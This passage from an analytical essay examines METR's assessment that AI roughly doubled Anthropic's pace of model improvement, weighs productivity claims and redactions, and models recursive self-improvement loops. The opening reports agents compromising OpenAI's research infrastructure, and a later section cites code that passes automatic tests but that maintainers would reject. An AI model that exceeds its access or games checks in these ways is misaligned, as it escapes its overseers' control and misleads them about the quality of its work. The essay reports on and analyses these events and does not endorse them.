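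Such choices slowed OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

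In the week after the August restriction, researchers used 59 percent fewer chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. But they used more chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. A human decision about one model can slow work on that model without slowing the company's overall research much.

### How a loop can speed up with people in it

Progress can accelerate even if every improvement still needs a person, as long as improvements take less and less of people's time. Suppose a fixed staff takes 12 months to produce the improvements for a new model. Suppose also that each new model halves the staff time needed per improvement, but the next model needs 50% more improvements. The next three models then take 9 months, 6.8 months and 5.1 months.

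If human time per improvement then stopped falling, the next two models would take 7.6 and 11.4 months, so the loop would slow down. Anthropic believes that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because people could concentrate on setting directions and leave the rest to Claude. That would be a large gain, but by this arithmetic it would happen only once unless better models also kept reducing the time needed to set directions, or made each direction more productive.

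The sixth premise is that the parts of the work that depend on people don't block the process. It is therefore plausible for problems with a clear score, where the human share is falling quickly, but it still lacks good evidence for open-ended research. People could also block the process deliberately by insisting on reviews that take a fixed amount of time.

Full automation would remove only the limits set by human time. Anthropic expects that the pace of a fully automated laboratory would still depend on how much computing power it had and how quickly it found more efficient methods. Kapoor and Narayanan add that unforeseen bottlenecks could appear once the present ones are gone, just as few people foresaw how much AI companies would come to depend on reinforcement learning environments and electricity.

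Research could also become harder more quickly than the AI workforce grew. Progress would keep slowing, even at a company with no human researchers, if the return to software research were at the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range.

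## Whether AI progress has measurably accelerated

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, the companies that use them most should be making faster progress than before. Until late 2026, outsiders could judge this only from released models and what the companies chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) used data from inside a leading company. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

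### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its gains in training efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on computing power and on running AI agents. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews and wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

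The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its researchers disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate.

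Much of the evidence for a faster trend comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, an earlier release, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the trend. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

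Doubling the rate of gain on this kind of index is a large change because the index is logarithmic. If Anthropic had previously gained 15 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, the recent pace of the best models, that would be equivalent to a 10-fold increase in effective compute each year, by the conversion used earlier. A rate 1.9 times as high would be 28.5 points a year, or about an 80-fold increase. The 80-fold figure is only an illustration, because the two indexes may not have quite the same scale.

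### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing quickly and had been a major source of past progress, so if Anthropic had begun to buy chips faster, its models could have improved faster without any stronger feedback from AI.

Ruling out this explanation also means that everything else must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Suppose growth in training compute had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assumed for the industry. If the old pace was 1, compute and better software each contributed 0.5. If the total is now 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before.

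METR had thought such a change unlikely. Improvements get harder to find, and many depend on larger training runs, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input to research. Anthropic's use of AI is an obvious candidate. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October.

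By this estimate, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure. Without AI, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate describes October 2026 and shouldn't be extended back over the whole year, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

The case against training compute as the explanation for the acceleration is stronger than the case against other explanations. A company can measure how much computing power a training run used, but it can't rerun the year without AI. Anthropic may also have hired better people, had a few unusually good ideas or shifted chips towards more productive experiments. METR had data on staff numbers and on who contributed to particular advances, so it could consider some of these explanations. It still lists causes unrelated to AI as a reason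 it may have overestimated the acceleration.

METR's finding is mostly about AI that helps people rather than AI that replaces them. Anthropic's staff said that AI sped up research mainly through assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

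This is consistent with the tests of research ability in the previous section. Agents that can't invent a good training method may still double a company's pace by writing the code, monitoring the runs and screening the ideas of people who can.

### Twelve times as productive?

The most dramatic numbers in the assessment are productivity estimates from Anthropic's staff. In late 2025, heavy users on staff reported a median twofold gain, which wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found hard to believe. Staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in the spring, and later a gain of about sixfold with Claude Mythos 5. A few months after that, in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

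METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and a gain in one person's work isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey more extensively, objecting to its small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and noting that people in similar surveys are poor at estimating their own gains from AI.

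It also isn't clear what respondents mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the fourfold figure strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but getting four hours of work from every employee for each hour they now put in, including meetings and thinking as well as programming, without anyone getting tired. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely. An employee who only estimates how much longer today's tasks would take without AI could honestly give a much higher figure, because many of those tasks would not have been worth doing without it.

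*My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives a far lower estimate for the spring, with a speedup of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This estimate is also one outsider's judgement.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported in June, rather than from opinion surveys. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive. A simple version of the argument treats research as a mix of coding and other work, with coding weighted at 40 percent. If the two can partly replace each other (σ = 1 in the formula), eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research. This result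 assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old code, which Anthropic itself doubts. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Experiments could settle the matter better than surveys. METR's second study of programmers began in August 2025 with 57 participants, each paid $50 an hour. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. METR (2026) reported in February that the spread of AI tools had since made this kind of measurement harder. A trial needs people who will sometimes work without AI, and those who gain the most from it have the strongest reason to refuse.

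Even if every researcher really became 12 times as productive, the company might move only twice as fast. In the earlier formula for labour and experimental compute, 12 times the labour with the same number of experiments makes research about 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5. The low company-wide figure therefore doesn't prove that the staff are wrong, and their answers add little to what the benchmark trend already shows.

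### How firm is the factor of two?

The AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI companies are good at training models to do. Progress on other tasks may be slower. In programming, for example, an entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If a company's models improve faster at passing tests than at writing code people want, their index scores can accelerate while their usefulness improves at the old rate.

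The baseline may also be too low. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, recent progress would be an acceleration of about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

New methods can also accelerate AI progress without any feedback from AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the ECI and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Reasoning models, which people invented, seem to have caused the acceleration. A method like that can raise the growth rate for a year or two, after which the rate may stay at the new level or fall back once developers have used up the easy gains.

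Industry-wide trends can also accelerate when no individual company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, both fairly steadily. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same thing can happen to a chart of the best model's score if a company on a steeper but steady path overtakes the others. METR's comparison avoids this problem by following one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind accelerated too.

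METR says it could also have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more research tasks are being automated, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. Because the estimate could be wrong in either direction, the claim that progress has sped up is much better supported than the claim that its speed has doubled. Even the low end of the confidence interval is a 1.5-fold speedup.

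### What the public cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

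McCandlish defended the decision by saying that an exact account of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. This concern is reasonable if the hidden pages describe new training methods. But withholding them also makes the claim of greatest public importance, that AI caused most of the acceleration, the hardest for outsiders to test.

An earlier Anthropic report shows why outside access is useful. The public version, from August, described a substantial speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.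 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met when the company either observes enough acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on the expected abilities of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the required effect from current models. The statement therefore adds a forecast from people who have seen unpublished data, but no new measurement.

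### Faster code or better methods?

METR saw data on how well Anthropic uses its chips, how efficiently it runs its models and how much it gets out of its training data. The published version is redacted and doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the acceleration, so readers can't tell how much came from speedups to training.

A rough calculation suggests that better infrastructure could explain only part of such an acceleration. In the example above, progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate adds an extra 13.5 points a year to the index, equivalent to about eight times as much effective compute. For a company now at 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, perfect code would add only about 6 points, as calculated earlier. That would explain less than half of the extra progress in one year and none in the next. An improvement from 40 to 60 percent would explain about a fifth of one year's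 extra progress.

The finding about training compute may narrow the possible causes further, depending on how METR measured compute. If METR counted operations, faster code would have shown up as more training compute, and METR would have ruled out most infrastructure speedups along with new chips. If it counted chips or the hours they ran, faster code could still be part of the cause.

If the index reflects real ability, most of the acceleration must therefore have come from better methods, better data, and more or better experiments. Faster code may have contributed indirectly, because it lets a company run more experiments and more AI agents on the same chips, and that contribution could be larger than the direct one. An agent that helps researchers discard a hundred bad ideas in a week has probably helped the next model more than an agent that tunes a kernel.

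### Task lengths and the use of AI at OpenAI

Later in November, METR published another report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that models' time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a horizon of around one hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

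A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. In a January clarification, METR (2026) stressed that models usually finish much faster than people and that the error bars are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the central estimate, a difference equal to more than seven months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

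This trend would count as acceleration only if the doubling time were falling. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The current figure of 3.6 months is a little shorter, but METR changed the tasks in between, so a difference this small doesn't mean much. The time horizons show that progress is fast but provide little evidence about whether it is still getting faster.

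OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power that runs coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. This share measures an input to research, and the output could have grown far less. The rise equals one doubling about every 27 days, a pace that can't last long because a share can't exceed 100 percent.

The increase still matters for interpreting the acceleration at Anthropic, if something similar happened there. When a company moves chips from other uses to AI agents, research speeds up even if the agents are no better than last month's. Some of the gain that METR attributes to AI may therefore come from using far more of it. That part will stop growing once the company has moved as many chips as it wants to, and any further speedup will have to come from better models or more chips.

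### From twice as fast to self-sustaining

Based on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz argues that the twofold speedup has come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. A naive extrapolation, Mowshowitz writes, would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to stop it. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

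Naam had argued almost the opposite in a September essay. If the loop were already powerful, progress should have been visibly speeding up, and Naam didn't find that in the record. Others who expected rapid automation had also predicted a smaller speedup than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's data count against Naam on whether progress has accelerated. It seems to have, and people without access to unreleased models were poorly placed to see it. But Naam's main claim was that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A doubled pace does not refute that, because even a loop too weak to sustain itself multiplies the progress that people and chips produce.

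As a rough check, software now contributes 1.4 to Anthropic's pace by the earlier division. About 0.7 of that comes from AI acceleration, so software progress is about twice what it would be without AI's help. If the overall acceleration is instead anywhere in METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, software progress is between about 1.4 and 2.8 times what it would be without that help.

Now suppose that people, chips and other outside inputs contribute a steady 1 to software progress in every round of the loop. AI adds an amount equal to the loop strength multiplied by the pace of the previous round. Starting from a pace of 1, three different loops would develop like this:

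| Rounds completed | Loop strength 0.6 | Loop strength 0.8 | Loop strength 1.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.60× | 1.80× | 2.10× |
| 2 | 1.96× | 2.44× | 3.31× |
| 3 | 2.18× | 2.95× | 4.64× |
| 4 | 2.31× | 3.36× | 6.11× |
| 5 | 2.38× | 3.69× | 7.72× |
| Eventual limit | 2.5× | 5× | none |

A pace of about 2 fits the weakest loop after two or three rounds and the strongest after one. The uncertainty in METR's estimate makes the loops even harder to tell apart, because every entry in the first column falls between 1.4 and 2.8. AI's share of software progress doesn't distinguish them either. That share is now about half, which would imply a loop strength of 0.5 if the pace had settled, but in the strongest loop AI also accounts for about half of progress after the first round (1.1 out of 2.1).

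This is why a single comparison between two periods can't support Mowshowitz's extrapolation. The extrapolation depends on each coming increase being at least as large as the last, and a strong loop differs from a weak one in whether that happens. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the result. Full automation by the end of 2027 would still leave open whether progress would sustain its own acceleration afterwards.

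The successive increases in pace would be more revealing than the pace itself. With a loop strength of 0.6, the pace rises by 0.6 in the first round, 0.36 in the second and 0.22 in the third. With a strength of 1.1, it rises by 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33. Researchers could begin to tell these patterns apart by measuring the pace over three or four generations of models with the same tasks and method. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so the data might accumulate quickly. But the loop strength can change over time, and a few noisy benchmark scores might hide the difference for a while.

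Outside inputs would also have to stay roughly constant, or the analyst would have to subtract their effect. Three increases in a row, each larger than the last, would mean little if the company had meanwhile tripled its chips or given ten times as many of them to AI agents. The evidence may be easier to interpret once the share of computing power used to run agents stops growing. If progress then slows, shifting chips to agents probably caused much of the earlier acceleration. If each new model still speeds up research by more than the last, with no matching rise in staff or chips, the loop has probably passed the threshold.
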